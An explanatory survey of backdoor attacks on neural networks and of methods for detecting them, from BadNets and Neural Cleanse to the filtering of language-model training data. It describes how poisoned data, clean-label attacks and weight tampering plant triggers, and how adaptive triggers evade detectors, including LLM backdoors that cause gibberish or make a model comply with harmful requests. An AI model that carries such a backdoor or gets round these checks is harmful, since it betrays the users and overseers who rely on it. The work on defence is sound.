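# Backdoor detection in trained models, and whether it can guarantee robustness in use

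## What is a backdoor, and what do detection and robustness mean?

A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a machine-learning model that appears only when the input contains a trigger, a pattern or condition that an attacker chose in advance. On all other inputs the model works as its user expects. Some researchers call it a trojan. Most research on backdoors concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, but other models can have backdoors too. In a language model, the trigger could be a date in the prompt, and the hidden behaviour could be writing code with a security flaw.

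The usual example of a backdoor is the traffic-sign classifier in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). The researchers trained a neural network to find US traffic signs in photographs taken from a car and classify them as stop, speed-limit or warning signs. They then trained a second network of the same design, but added photographs of stop signs that they had altered with a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note and labelled "speed limit". The yellow square is the trigger, and "speed limit" is the target class, the label the attacker wants triggered inputs to receive. When the researchers photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note on it, the second network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence.

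Two numbers describe such a model. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that it classifies correctly. This was 90.0 per cent for the honest network and 89.3 per cent for the backdoored one. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Here, the backdoored network classified 90.3 per cent of the stop signs with a yellow square as speed-limit signs. The square alone does not explain this result. In a companion experiment, where the attacker wanted any wrong label, the square lowered the honest network's accuracy from 90.0 to 82.0 per cent and the backdoored network's from 86.4 to 1.3 per cent.

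In the sign example, the backdoor changes the label of stop signs only. Other backdoors make the model assign any input with the trigger to the target class. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues) gives the example of a face recogniser that identifies everybody as Bill Gates if a certain symbol is in the picture. For backdoors of this kind, *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2022) leaves pictures from the target class out of the attack success rate, because a picture of Bill Gates that is identified as Bill Gates is no evidence of a backdoor.

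A buyer of the sign classifier can measure its clean accuracy but not its attack success rate, because measuring that requires the trigger, which the attacker keeps secret. Gu and colleagues imagine a buyer who accepts a model if its accuracy on the buyer's own test photographs reaches an agreed level. A backdoored model can easily pass this test, so finding a backdoor requires a different kind of test. When Gu and colleagues used a picture of a flower as the trigger instead of the yellow square, the backdoored network scored 90.2 per cent on clean photographs, slightly better than the network without a backdoor.

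Surveys generally treat *BadNets* as the start of the field, though other groups published similar attacks in the same year. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), Tran, Li and Mądry wrote that nobody knew of an effective defence, and they proposed a way to find the altered examples in a training set. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) proposed another way to find them, and *Neural Cleanse* (2019) introduced a method for examining a finished model. In February 2019 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced a programme called TrojAI, which started work in 2020. Its research teams tried to tell backdoored models from clean ones, and Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues report the results in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In *SoK* (2025), Abad, Krček and colleagues counted three papers on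 backdoor defences from 2019 at nine leading conferences, and 51 from 2023.

Backdoors are easy to confuse with adversarial examples, which are inputs that fool a model in which nobody has planted anything. Gu and colleagues mention another research group that designed stickers to make an honestly trained network misread a stop sign. That group had to search for a pattern that worked, whereas an attacker with a backdoor can choose almost any pattern, including an inconspicuous one, because the model has been trained to respond to it. This difference in how the model was trained may not show in its behaviour. A sticker that reliably makes a model read stop signs as speed-limit signs looks much the same from outside in both cases.

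### How a backdoor gets in, and what the defender can see

An attacker can tamper with the sign classifier at several points, and the point they choose largely determines what the defender has to examine.

One way to install a backdoor is data poisoning, in which the attacker alters training examples and leaves the training to somebody else. A carmaker that trains its own classifier might gather photographs from the internet, and the attacker would only need to get some altered ones into that collection. Tran and colleagues found that 250 altered images could install a backdoor in a model trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. The backdoor worked on about 90 per cent of triggered test images, while clean accuracy stayed at the 92 to 93 per cent that a clean model reaches.

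The defender can inspect the most when the attack is data poisoning, because whoever trains the model can examine the training data, the training process and the resulting model. But modern models need so much data, much of it from the web, that no developer can check every example. The altered examples also do not always look wrong. If the attacker changes labels as well as pictures, a careful inspector may notice a stop sign labelled "speed limit". But Guo and colleagues also describe clean-label attacks, in which the attacker alters only pictures that already belong to the target class, so every label is correct.

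Training is expensive, so many firms pay somebody else to do it or download a trained model. A dishonest trainer can change the data, the labels, the settings of the learning algorithm, or the weights (the numbers that determine how a network responds to an input). The customer usually has some clean photographs to test the model with, but never sees the training data. Further training by the customer does not necessarily remove the backdoor. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network trained on US traffic signs and retrained its last layers to recognise Swedish ones. The new network correctly classified 74.9 per cent of clean photographs, but only 61.6 per cent of photographs with the old trigger. For a network retrained from a US network without a backdoor, the figures were 72.7 and 70.2 per cent.

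An attacker may also edit the weights after honest training, for instance by tampering with a copy in a public repository. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, point out that such edits may leave no signature in the training data, and they recommend checking where a model file came from and whether anyone has altered it since. Even full access to the training data would not help the defender here, but the defender does have the model file. Malicious code and changes to the network's architecture are rarer in the literature and put the defender in a similar position, because any evidence is in the software and the model.

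The last route is federated learning, in which participants keep their data and send model updates to a server, which combines them into a shared model. Suppose several carmakers train a sign classifier this way, and one of them is malicious or has been hacked. That carmaker can send updates that put a backdoor in the shared model. Whoever runs the server can inspect the updates and the shared model, but not the photographs used to produce the updates, because keeping those private is one reason to use federated learning.

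### What a detector can inspect

Given these routes, a detector can examine a dataset, a finished model, a single input, or a participant's update, and the task differs a good deal for each.

A dataset detector looks for poisoned examples before or during training, so that the developer can delete them and train again. For the sign classifier, it would have to pick out the stickered stop signs from thousands of ordinary photographs. A model detector checks whether the finished classifier has a backdoor, usually without knowing what the trigger looks like or which class is the target. An input detector checks each new photograph for a trigger while the model is in use. It has to be quick because, as Guo and colleagues note, a self-driving car needs the answer in time to act on it. A fourth kind of detector, for federated learning, runs on the server. It compares the updates that arrive in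 each round of training and tries to leave out the malicious ones. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, describes many such rules for combining updates.

Of the 183 papers on defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed, nearly 60 per cent deal with a model after training and 33 per cent with the training itself. Fewer than 5 per cent concern the stage before training or combine several stages. They consider this imbalance a mistake because it neglects the stages where a defence can do more. Reese and colleagues explain that TrojAI chose finished models because many organisations get their models from outside and can see little or nothing of how they were made. Both positions seem right, but for different defenders. A developer who has the training data should use it, whereas someone who buys a sign classifier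 can only work on the finished model.

A defender's options also depend on their access to the finished model. With white-box access, the defender can see the weights and follow what happens inside the network as it processes a picture. With black-box access, the defender can only submit inputs and see the outputs, like a customer who rents a model over the internet. Vassilev and colleagues apply the same terms to attackers, according to how much they know about the system. Most detectors also need a set of trustworthy, clean examples as a reference for normal behaviour, which Abad and colleagues describe as a standard assumption in the literature.

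### Two kinds of claim

Whichever of these it inspects, a detector is a statistical test. It computes a score for the item, such as how far a model's weights depart from those of models known to be clean, and flags the item if the score crosses a threshold. It can flag a clean item (a false positive) or miss a backdoored one (a false negative). Guo and colleagues measure detectors by the true positive rate, the share of backdoored items that the detector flags, and the true negative rate, the share of clean items that it does not flag. Both should be close to 1. For a given detector, moving the threshold usually raises one rate and lowers the other.

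When backdoors are rare, even an accurate detector can be wrong about most of the models it flags. Suppose that a firm screens 1,000 downloaded models, ten of which have backdoors, and that its detector correctly classifies 90 per cent of the backdoored models and 90 per cent of the clean ones. It will flag nine backdoored models and 99 clean ones, so only one flagged model in twelve has a backdoor. The tenth backdoored model will pass as clean and go into use.

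It can also be unclear what a detector has found. A network that keeps misreading one kind of sign may have a backdoor, or it may just have been trained badly. Reese and colleagues write that false positives were a major problem throughout TrojAI, and that they were often ordinary model errors of this kind. Adversarial examples added to the confusion, for the reason given above. The evaluators tried to limit both problems by building test models that were highly accurate and about as resistant to adversarial examples as they could reasonably make them. This made the test of the detectors fairer, but a firm that downloads a model cannot assume that its developer took the same care.

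A robustness guarantee is a statement about predictions that holds for every attack within stated limits. For example, if an attacker may change at most 100 pixels of a photograph x, the guarantee for a classifier f is that f(x′) = f(x) for every photograph x′ that differs from x in at most 100 pixels. The limits can also concern the training data. The guarantee might then be that x would have received the same label no matter which 50 training examples an attacker had replaced. A proof of such a statement for a particular prediction is called a certificate.

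Such a statement is narrower than the word "guarantee" suggests. It rules out a change in the prediction only within set limits, and the prediction may have been wrong to begin with. Tran and colleagues observe that a model robust to all changes up to a certain size is also robust to any trigger of that size, whether or not anyone knows about the trigger. But the triggers in their experiments, some just a single pixel, were outside the range that methods of the time could cover, because letting even one pixel take any value counts as a large change on the usual scale.

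Detection and guarantees are different kinds of claim. A detector is used to judge whether the sign classifier has something hidden in it, with some rate of error. A guarantee concerns which label the classifier will give to a particular photograph, whatever an attacker does within the limits. Passing a detector's test therefore doesn't guarantee any of the classifier's predictions, and some predictions can be guaranteed even if the classifier has a backdoor.

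## How are poisoned training examples and triggered inputs picked out?

A developer who has the training data can search it for poisoned examples, such as the stickered stop signs labelled "speed limit". Tran and colleagues tried their detector directly on the raw pictures and found the signal too weak, because ordinary pictures of the same thing already vary a lot. In the two oldest methods for searching a dataset, the developer therefore first trains a network on the suspect data, letting it learn any backdoor, and then examines how the network represents each picture.

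### Activation clustering

A neural network processes a picture in layers, and the numbers that a layer computes are its activations. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* uses the activations of the last hidden layer, just before the output. A backdoored network gives the label "speed limit" both to a real speed-limit sign and to a stop sign with the sticker. It detects the features of a speed-limit sign in the first picture and those of a stop sign plus the sticker in the second, so the activations should differ.

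The developer runs every training example through the network, records the activations and sorts them by label. The developer then compresses each example's activations into a short list of numbers, because distances between points become uninformative in thousands of dimensions. An algorithm called k-means splits each class into two groups, placing each example in the group whose average is closest to it.

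K-means always produces two groups, even in a clean class, so the developer still has to decide whether one of them is poisoned. The simplest clue is size. In the original tests, clean classes split roughly in half, while more than 99 per cent of poisoned examples landed in a different group from the legitimate ones. A class with 10 per cent poison would split about 10 to 90. Another clue is the silhouette score, which measures how well two groups fit the data. Scores above a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15 suggested poison. The check that takes the most computation is to train a new network without the suspect group and have it classify that group. If the group is labelled as speed-limit signs but the new network classifies most of it as stop signs, the group is probably poisoned, and the developer also learns which class the images came from.

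A person can then inspect the suspect group. For the speed-limit class, a mosaic of that group showed stop signs with Post-it notes on them, which were clearly not a natural variety of speed-limit sign. Unlike most detectors, the method needs no trusted clean data.

### Spectral signatures and SPECTRE

Spectral signatures, the method of Tran and colleagues, gives each example a score instead of splitting the class in two. Write R(x) for the representation of an example x, meaning its activations in one of the later layers. For each class, the developer computes the average representation R̂ and subtracts it from the representation of every example. The resulting vectors form a matrix, and its top singular vector v is the direction in which the class varies most. The score of example xᵢ is

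τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̂) · v)²

which is its squared distance from the class average along that direction. The developer deletes the examples with the highest scores and trains a new network from scratch on the rest.

This works when the poisoned examples form a small group far from the others, because the group increases the class's spread in its own direction, and v then points towards it. In one experiment, the researchers added pictures of planes with a coloured pixel to the bird class. The top singular value, which measures the spread along v, rose from 1,194 to 1,613, while the second rose only from 1,116 to 1,207.

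Tran and colleagues also prove a condition under which the method succeeds. Let μ_D and μ_W be the average representations of the clean and the poisoned examples, ε the poisoned share of the class, and σ² an upper limit on how much either group varies in any direction. If

‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

then some threshold on the distance along v puts all but a fraction ε of each group on its own side. With 5 per cent poison, the two averages must be about 11σ apart, and with 1 per cent about 24σ. The constant is loose, so the method can work at smaller distances, but the condition does show why a few poisoned examples are harder to find than many.

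The developer must also guess how many examples to delete. Tran and colleagues delete 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned examples they expect from every class, since the target class is unknown. On CIFAR-10, a guess of 250 means deleting 3,750 of about 50,000 pictures, at least 3,500 of them clean. These false positives do little harm here because the retrained network doesn't need those pictures.

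False negatives matter more than false positives. In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found that some amounts of poison are large enough for the attack to work but too small for spectral signatures to detect. They used a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10 and compared spectral signatures, a version of activation clustering and their own method. The table gives the attack success rate of the retrained network, in per cent.

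| Poisoned pictures | No defence | Clustering | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94.2 | 82.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 250 | 89.0 | 90.4 | 88.0 | 0.1 |
| 125 | 62.7 | 84.2 | 83.4 | 0.0 |

With 125 poisoned pictures, both older methods made the backdoor stronger. They deleted clean pictures from the target class and left most of the poisoned ones, which then made up a larger share of that class.

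The older score fails here because clean pictures vary much more in some directions than in others. If the poisoned group is small, v aligns with this natural variation and the score misses the group. To correct for this, SPECTRE first reduces each representation from 4,096 numbers to a few dozen or so. It then estimates the average and spread of the clean examples with robust statistics, which a minority of corrupted points cannot shift very far. It uses this estimate to rescale the data so that the clean examples vary equally in every direction, which makes the poisoned ones stand out. The final score combines an example's overall distance from the centre with its distance along the directions of greatest remaining variation, because each measure alone failed on some attacks.

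SPECTRE also did well against clean-label attacks, in which every label is correct. In one test it found all 62 poisoned pictures, while clustering found five and spectral signatures found none. But the mathematical guarantee behind the robust estimates requires clean data that follow a bell curve, and far more examples than the 5,000 that CIFAR-10 has in each class. The evidence for SPECTRE is therefore experimental, like that for the older methods.

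All three methods assume that poisoned examples are separable from clean ones in the network's representations. This assumption may fail when the trigger is subtle. Guo and colleagues give the single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10 as a case where the poisoned and clean representations do not separate well. An adaptive attacker can also design poisoned examples whose representations differ little from those of clean examples.

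The methods also rely on poisoned examples being a minority of their class. Abad and colleagues tested spectral signatures on CIFAR-100, which has 500 training pictures in each of 100 classes. After the defence, the average attack success rate was 41 per cent with 0.5 per cent of the training set poisoned, and 95 per cent with 20 per cent poisoned. Some of the rise occurs because attacks get stronger with more poison. But 1 per cent of this training set is 500 pictures, as many as a whole class. If the poisoned pictures all carry one target label, then at the higher rates they outnumber the clean pictures with that label, and the clean ones are the outliers.

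### Telling a trigger from a natural feature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that better statistics would not remove the need for such assumptions. Robust statistics can find planted outliers given a rough description of clean data, but nobody has such a description for photographs.

In their main example, they pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and left the label "cat" unchanged. A network trained on these pictures was more likely to label a picture of something else "cat" when they added a hat to it. The hat is a trigger if an attacker put it there, but a natural feature of the data if the photographs came from people who dress up their cats. The pictures and labels could be identical in both cases, so the developer cannot tell which it is by analysing the dataset alone.

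Networks sometimes respond to trigger-like patterns even when no attacker has poisoned their training data. Khaddaj and colleagues made a network trained on ordinary ImageNet pictures classify pictures of other things as "tennis ball" by adding a small tennis ball to them. Antlers have the same effect for "deer" on CIFAR-10. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports a test of activation clustering on trigger-like patterns from honestly trained networks. The silhouette scores of clean sets overlapped with those of sets containing triggered pictures, and many clean sets looked more suspicious than the triggered ones.

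The argument rules out a detector that works without any assumptions, but one could still work for a known kind of attack. A developer may also have other evidence, for instance that all the cats with hats came from one unfamiliar website. A detector that finds a suspicious group has found examples that fit its designers' idea of a backdoor, but this doesn't establish that somebody planted them.

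Khaddaj and colleagues choose an assumption of their own, which is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define strength by asking how much one more example changes the network. For a feature such as "contains a red square", let g(k) be the network's average performance on examples with that feature, measured against their training labels, when exactly k training examples have it. The strength of the feature at k is

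s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

Adding one picture of a rare dog breed to the training set helps a network recognise that breed much better, while adding one more picture containing sky changes almost nothing. A trigger must have little effect on a network trained without poisoned examples, or the network would already be compromised, and a large effect on one trained with all of them, or the attack would fail. Its effect must therefore rise steeply at some number of poisoned examples in between. If a natural feature were stronger than the trigger, it would make a better trigger, and a detector would have no reason to pick out the weaker one.

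To find the strongest feature, they trained 100,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 and estimated how much each training picture affects the prediction on every other. They then searched for groups of pictures that strongly support one another's labels, using an approximate method because an exact search would take too long, and deleted the tenth of the dataset that appeared in these groups most often. Across eight attacks, networks retrained on the remaining pictures correctly classified 83 to 85 per cent of triggered pictures, against 11 to 76 per cent without a defence. In the first of these attacks, 1.5 per cent of the pictures were poisoned and relabelled, and an undefended network classified 20 per cent of triggered pictures correctly. Activation clustering did not change this figure, spectral signatures raised it to 31 per cent, and SPECTRE, which had done very well in its designers'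 own tests, made almost no difference.

These results support the assumption, but the method is far from practical. Most developers cannot train 100,000 networks. An earlier method, which assumes that poisoned examples do not help a network classify clean ones, did slightly better on six of the eight attacks, though much worse on the last. In one case with 5 per cent poison, the trigger's measured strength was close to zero because half of the poisoned pictures were enough to install the backdoor. Khaddaj and colleagues fixed this by training on smaller subsets, but they had noticed the problem by checking against the true list of poisoned pictures, which a developer does not have. The method also deletes a tenth of the data even when none of it is poisoned, because clean datasets have a strongest feature too.

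### Filtering the training data of language models

Most of this work concerns datasets of some 50,000 small pictures, whereas language models learn from billions of words, mostly from the public web. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of documents an attacker needs hardly depends on the size of the model or its dataset. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1 per cent, which would be an enormous amount for a large model.

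The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Half of the models, including all those of the two larger sizes, were trained on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, a standard ratio. The other half, all of the two smaller sizes, were trained on half or double that amount. At the standard ratio, the largest models read 260 billion tokens, over 20 times as many as the smallest. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset and trained every combination three times. The backdoor made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They measured this with perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted an attack as successful if perplexity increased by 50 after the trigger.

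The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, and perplexity rose by more than 200. At the standard ratio of training tokens to parameters, those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for the smallest models and 0.00016 per cent for the largest.

The team found the same pattern with other backdoors. One made a model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. Another, added during fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset), made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how many poisoned examples this attack needed. But all of these behaviours are fairly simple. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, and the team did not test whether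 backdoors from the first stage of training survive the safety training that a commercial model goes through afterwards.

A developer therefore cannot rely on the volume of clean text to dilute the poison. The filtering methods for pictures are also hard to apply to web text, because they compare examples that share a label and web text has no labels. The version for program code in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) needs labels too. If a developer treated the largest model's whole dataset as one class, the condition that Tran and colleagues proved would require the poisoned and clean averages to be nearly 2,000σ apart.

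However, a filter does not have to be perfect. If 100 poisoned documents are too few for this particular attack to work, a filter that catches 60 per cent of 250 is enough to stop it. The filter can also discard some ordinary documents by mistake. If ordinary documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, the largest dataset would contain some 155 million of them, and wrongly discarding one in a thousand would remove 155,000, which is too few to matter. But the attacker can respond by planting 625 documents instead of 250, so that 250 still get through, and 625 is still a tiny number. Gibberish is also among the easiest kinds of poison to recognise, and a filter that catches it may miss documents that read like normal text. Souly and colleagues do see one advantage for the defender, which is that the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents first, and the developer can inspect the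 dataset and the model afterwards with whatever methods exist by then.

### Screening inputs while the model is in use

Someone who buys a finished classifier has no training data to filter, but can check each input as it arrives. The best-known method for this is *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019), which relies on a good trigger working on almost any picture.

STRIP tests an incoming photograph by blending copies of it with different clean pictures that the defender has kept. The network then classifies each blend. The network is usually unsure what the blends of an ordinary photograph show. If the photograph contains a trigger, the trigger survives the blending, and the network confidently assigns every blend to the target class. In an example with handwritten digits, the network gave an ordinary 8 various labels when it was blended with other digits, but it always labelled an 8 with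 a small square in the corner as a 7.

Gao and colleagues measure this uncertainty by the average entropy of the predictions,

H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ yₙᵢ log₂ yₙᵢ

where yₙᵢ is the probability that the network assigns to class i for blend n. H is near zero when the network is almost certain about every blend, and STRIP flags an input whose H is below a threshold. The defender can set this threshold without ever having seen a trigger, by measuring H for many clean pictures and choosing the value that, say, 1 per cent of them fall below. That fixes the false positive rate in advance, as long as the pictures in use resemble those in the defender's set.

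The researchers tested 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered pictures for each trigger. On CIFAR-10 and on German traffic signs, STRIP missed no triggered pictures, even at a false positive rate of 0.5 per cent. It also worked with a nearly transparent trigger and one that covered the whole picture. With the square trigger on handwritten digits, it missed 1.85 per cent of triggered pictures at a false positive rate of 1 per cent, and 0.75 per cent at a rate of 3 per cent. The paper's summary figure of under 1 per cent missed at a 1 per cent false positive rate is therefore a little too favourable for that trigger.

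Screening takes time because the network has to classify the blends as well as the photograph. For traffic signs, ten blends were enough. Making and classifying them took 6.1 milliseconds, while classifying a photograph normally took 4.6. The delay would probably be acceptable in a car, especially one that processed the blends in parallel, but it would be a bigger problem for a large model that is already slow. Abad and colleagues found that only about 5 per cent of papers on backdoor defences report running times.

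False positives may be the bigger problem. With a false positive rate of 1 per cent, a car that reads 300 signs a day would flag about three harmless ones, and it would have to respond to each, for example by slowing down or alerting the driver. Since real triggers are rare, nearly all of these alerts would be false, and drivers might soon learn to ignore them.

STRIP's assumption fails if the trigger works only on certain classes, as the stop-sign backdoor does. Gao and colleagues tested a trigger that worked on seven of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Triggered and clean pictures still had different entropy distributions, but they concluded that a defender would need examples of triggered pictures to use this difference, and left the problem to future work. Abbasi and colleagues add that triggers that depend on the individual input, or that still work after a detector alters the input, can also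 defeat run-time screening.

Later methods of this type have done worse in independent tests than STRIP did in those run by its developers. Abad and colleagues tested Scale-Up, a 2023 detector that checks whether a prediction stays the same when the pixel values are multiplied. On CIFAR-100, backdoors still succeeded 49 per cent of the time when 0.5 per cent of the training data was poisoned, and 84 per cent of the time when 20 per cent was. These figures are averages over five attacks, some with triggers much subtler than a square in the corner. The testers also kept Scale-Up's default settings, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

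A more recent approach examines why the network made a prediction instead of disturbing the input. Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) developed it in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* for a network that sorts records of internet traffic into harmless and malicious. In such networks, the output for a single record can be written as a weighted sum of its features, so the defender can calculate how much each feature contributed. The defender groups records with similar contributions and compares each group with the largest one, which should represent normal behaviour. A trigger shows up as a feature whose contribution is unusually large and consistent throughout a small group. In the test, the trigger was hidden in a routine setting of the data packets, and it was enough for 1 per cent of the records to contain it. Once the defender knows the pattern,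 a filter can block new records that match it or raise an alert.

Unlike STRIP, this method needs a dataset in which the trigger already occurs, so it suits a developer with suspect training data better than a buyer with a finished model. Høyheim and colleagues tested it on a neural network with about 10,500 weights, which is tiny by current standards. It also has the problem Khaddaj and colleagues described, that a legitimate feature that strongly affects the prediction can look just like a backdoor. Høyheim and colleagues rely on a person who knows network traffic to tell the two apart.

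## How can a trained classifier be examined for a backdoor?

Before a purchased traffic-sign classifier goes into use, the buyer can look for a backdoor only in the model itself. Most detectors for this situation calculate a number for each class and flag the model if one class's number differs sharply from the others. The kinds of trigger a detector can find depend on what it calculates.

### Neural Cleanse

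Neural Cleanse, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, uses trigger inversion, an optimisation search for an input pattern that acts like a trigger in the suspect model. Without a backdoor, a pattern that makes a classifier label every sign "speed limit" has to cover much of the picture, because it must override the features of all the other signs. In a backdoored model, the attacker's sticker already does this, so the smallest pattern that works should be no larger than the sticker.

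The defender treats each class in turn as the possible target and searches for a mask m and a pattern Δ. The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel, and a clean picture x becomes

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

where the multiplication is pixel by pixel. A pixel with a mask value of 0 stays as it was, and one with a value of 1 takes its colour from the pattern. For a possible target class yₜ, the search minimises

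ℓ(yₜ, f(x′)) + λ‖m‖₁

over a set of clean pictures. The loss ℓ is high when the classifier f does not give the altered picture the label yₜ. The term ‖m‖₁ is the sum of the mask values, so it is roughly the number of pixels that the pattern replaces, and λ determines how much size counts. Neural Cleanse adjusts λ during the search so that more than 99 per cent of the clean pictures end up in class yₜ.

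This produces one mask size per class, and the detector must then decide whether the smallest is abnormally small. Suppose a ten-class model has mask sizes of 20, 90, 95, 98, 100, 102, 104, 105, 108 and 110. The median is 101, and the distances from it are 81, 11, 6, 3, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7 and 9. The median of these distances, called the median absolute deviation, is 5. It is multiplied by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation for data that follow a bell curve, which gives about 7.4. The anomaly index of a class is its distance from the median divided by this scaled deviation. The smallest mask has an index of 81/7.4, or about 10.9, far above the threshold of 2, so the detector flags the model and names that class as the target. The next smallest mask has an index of 1.5. Unusually large masks don't count, because a class that is hard to reach is not suspicious.

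The median absolute deviation works better here than the standard deviation, which the outlier itself inflates. The standard deviation of these ten sizes is about 25, which puts the smallest mask only 2.9 standard deviations below the mean.

Wang, Yao and colleagues tested six backdoored models that recognised digits, traffic signs or faces. All six had an index above 3, while their clean counterparts were all below 2. In the four models with BadNets-style backdoors, the recovered pattern had the same position as the real trigger and looked roughly like it. In the other two, it was elsewhere in the picture and six to eleven times smaller than the real trigger, but it activated the backdoor just as well. A recovered pattern is therefore evidence of a shortcut in the model, but it may not match the attacker's trigger.

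The search can take a long time because it runs once per class. For a model that recognised 1,283 people, it took 14.6 seconds per class, or 5.2 hours in total. Stopping most of the searches early reduced the total to 1.3 hours, but a full search on the largest models could take up to 17 days.

False positives are a bigger problem than the original results suggest. If the mask sizes of clean classes followed a bell curve, each would have about a 2 per cent chance of falling below the threshold, so the detector would flag roughly one clean ten-class model in five. *MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022), a later paper proposing a rival detector, reports that the original detector flagged 43 per cent of clean CIFAR-10 models. Having very few classes can also cause false positives. The sign classifier in *BadNets* has three, and with three numbers the median absolute deviation is the smaller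 of the two gaps between neighbouring values. Unremarkable mask sizes of 80, 100 and 105 would therefore be enough to flag such a model.

Wang, Yao and colleagues also tested where the method fails. When they enlarged the trigger on 32-by-32-pixel traffic signs, the recovered mask grew too, and detection failed once the trigger was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the picture. In the example with ten masks, the detector would flag a smallest mask of 85 but not one of 87. Detection also became very difficult when more than eight of the 43 sign classes were targets of separate backdoors. The searches still found all the triggers, but small masks were no longer unusual.

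Third, Neural Cleanse can miss backdoors that work only on some classes, such as the one that affects only stop signs, because it searches for a pattern that works on pictures from every class other than the target. The defender can instead search each pair of source and target classes separately, but 43 classes would require 1,806 searches.

### Triggers that cover the whole picture

A trigger can be a patch, but it can also be a colour filter, a slight warping of the picture or a faint pattern across all of it. Neural Cleanse penalises every pixel that the mask covers, so it counts these triggers as very large even if nobody can see them. A warp or filter changes each picture differently, so no single mask and pattern can reproduce it. The search then returns some other pattern, and the target class may not stand out.

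Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, searched for triggers in a network's features, the activations of a late layer, instead of in the pixels. A trigger must have some common effect inside the network, however it changes the pixels, because the network gives all the triggered pictures the same label. They examined networks with six kinds of backdoor and found that the neurons most involved in the backdoor had similar activations for most triggered pictures, regardless of what else was in the pictures.

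Their method, FeatureRE, splits the network into a part A, which turns a picture into activations, and a part B, which turns activations into a label. Instead of pasting on a patch, a small neural network F alters the whole picture. The search minimises

ℓ(yₜ, B((1 − m) · a + m · t))

Here a = A(x) is the list of activations for a clean picture, m is now a mask over neurons, and t is the average activation of the masked neurons when F has altered the pictures. The search limits how much F may change the pictures and what share of the neurons the mask may cover, and it requires the masked activations to be nearly the same for every altered picture. The defender flags the model if overwriting the masked activations with t makes it classify more than 80 per cent of the pictures as yₜ.

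Across experiments with four datasets and seven types of attack, the average detection accuracy was 93 per cent. The method is more general than Neural Cleanse but still relies on assumptions about the trigger. F must change the appearance of pictures only slightly, and the defender must set each of the three limits.

Giving the search more ways to alter a picture also makes it more likely to end in an adversarial example, which it could find in a clean model too. *DISTIL* (Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues, 2025) tried to avoid adversarial examples by searching only among patterns that an image generator can produce.

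DISTIL uses a diffusion model, a generator that starts from random noise and turns it into an image over many small steps. For each pair of a source and a target class, DISTIL steers every step in the direction that raises the suspect classifier's probability for the target and lowers it for the source. It also adds a little random noise each time before consulting the classifier. Adversarial patterns tend to depend on exact pixel values, so the noise disrupts them, while a planted trigger should survive it. The defender then adds the finished pattern δ to clean pictures x of the source class and calculates

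score = average of [p(target | x + δ) − p(source | x + δ)]

where p is the probability that the classifier assigns. The score of the whole model is the highest score of any pair. It is close to 1 if some pattern moves nearly all pictures of one class confidently into another.

Mirzaei and colleagues tested DISTIL on BackdoorBench, a public collection of attacks and defences. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was between 84 and 95 per cent for eleven attacks, compared with 52 to 76 per cent for Neural Cleanse. But a competing inversion method beat DISTIL on warped pictures, and an older one, K-Arm, beat it in three of six rounds of the TrojAI benchmark. Mirzaei and colleagues report the same TrojAI figures as accuracies in the paper and as AUC in its supplement, which makes them hard to compare with other results.

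The title also calls the method data-free, but this is true only of the search. To score a pattern, the defender has to try it on clean pictures. Searching every pair of classes is also slow. According to the supplement to *DISTIL*, the search took an average of 14.4 hours per model in the last of these rounds, where models had up to 130 classes. A faster version took 0.2 hours by pairing each target class only with the source class that the network represents most differently from it.

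*CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) deals with whole-picture triggers in a newer kind of classifier, built on CLIP, a large model that matches pictures with text. Firms can adapt CLIP to their own classes by prompt tuning. In the version Jindal and colleagues studied, a small added network adjusts the text for each picture while the rest of the model stays fixed. A dishonest provider can put the backdoor in this small network, where detectors that examine the main image network would miss it.

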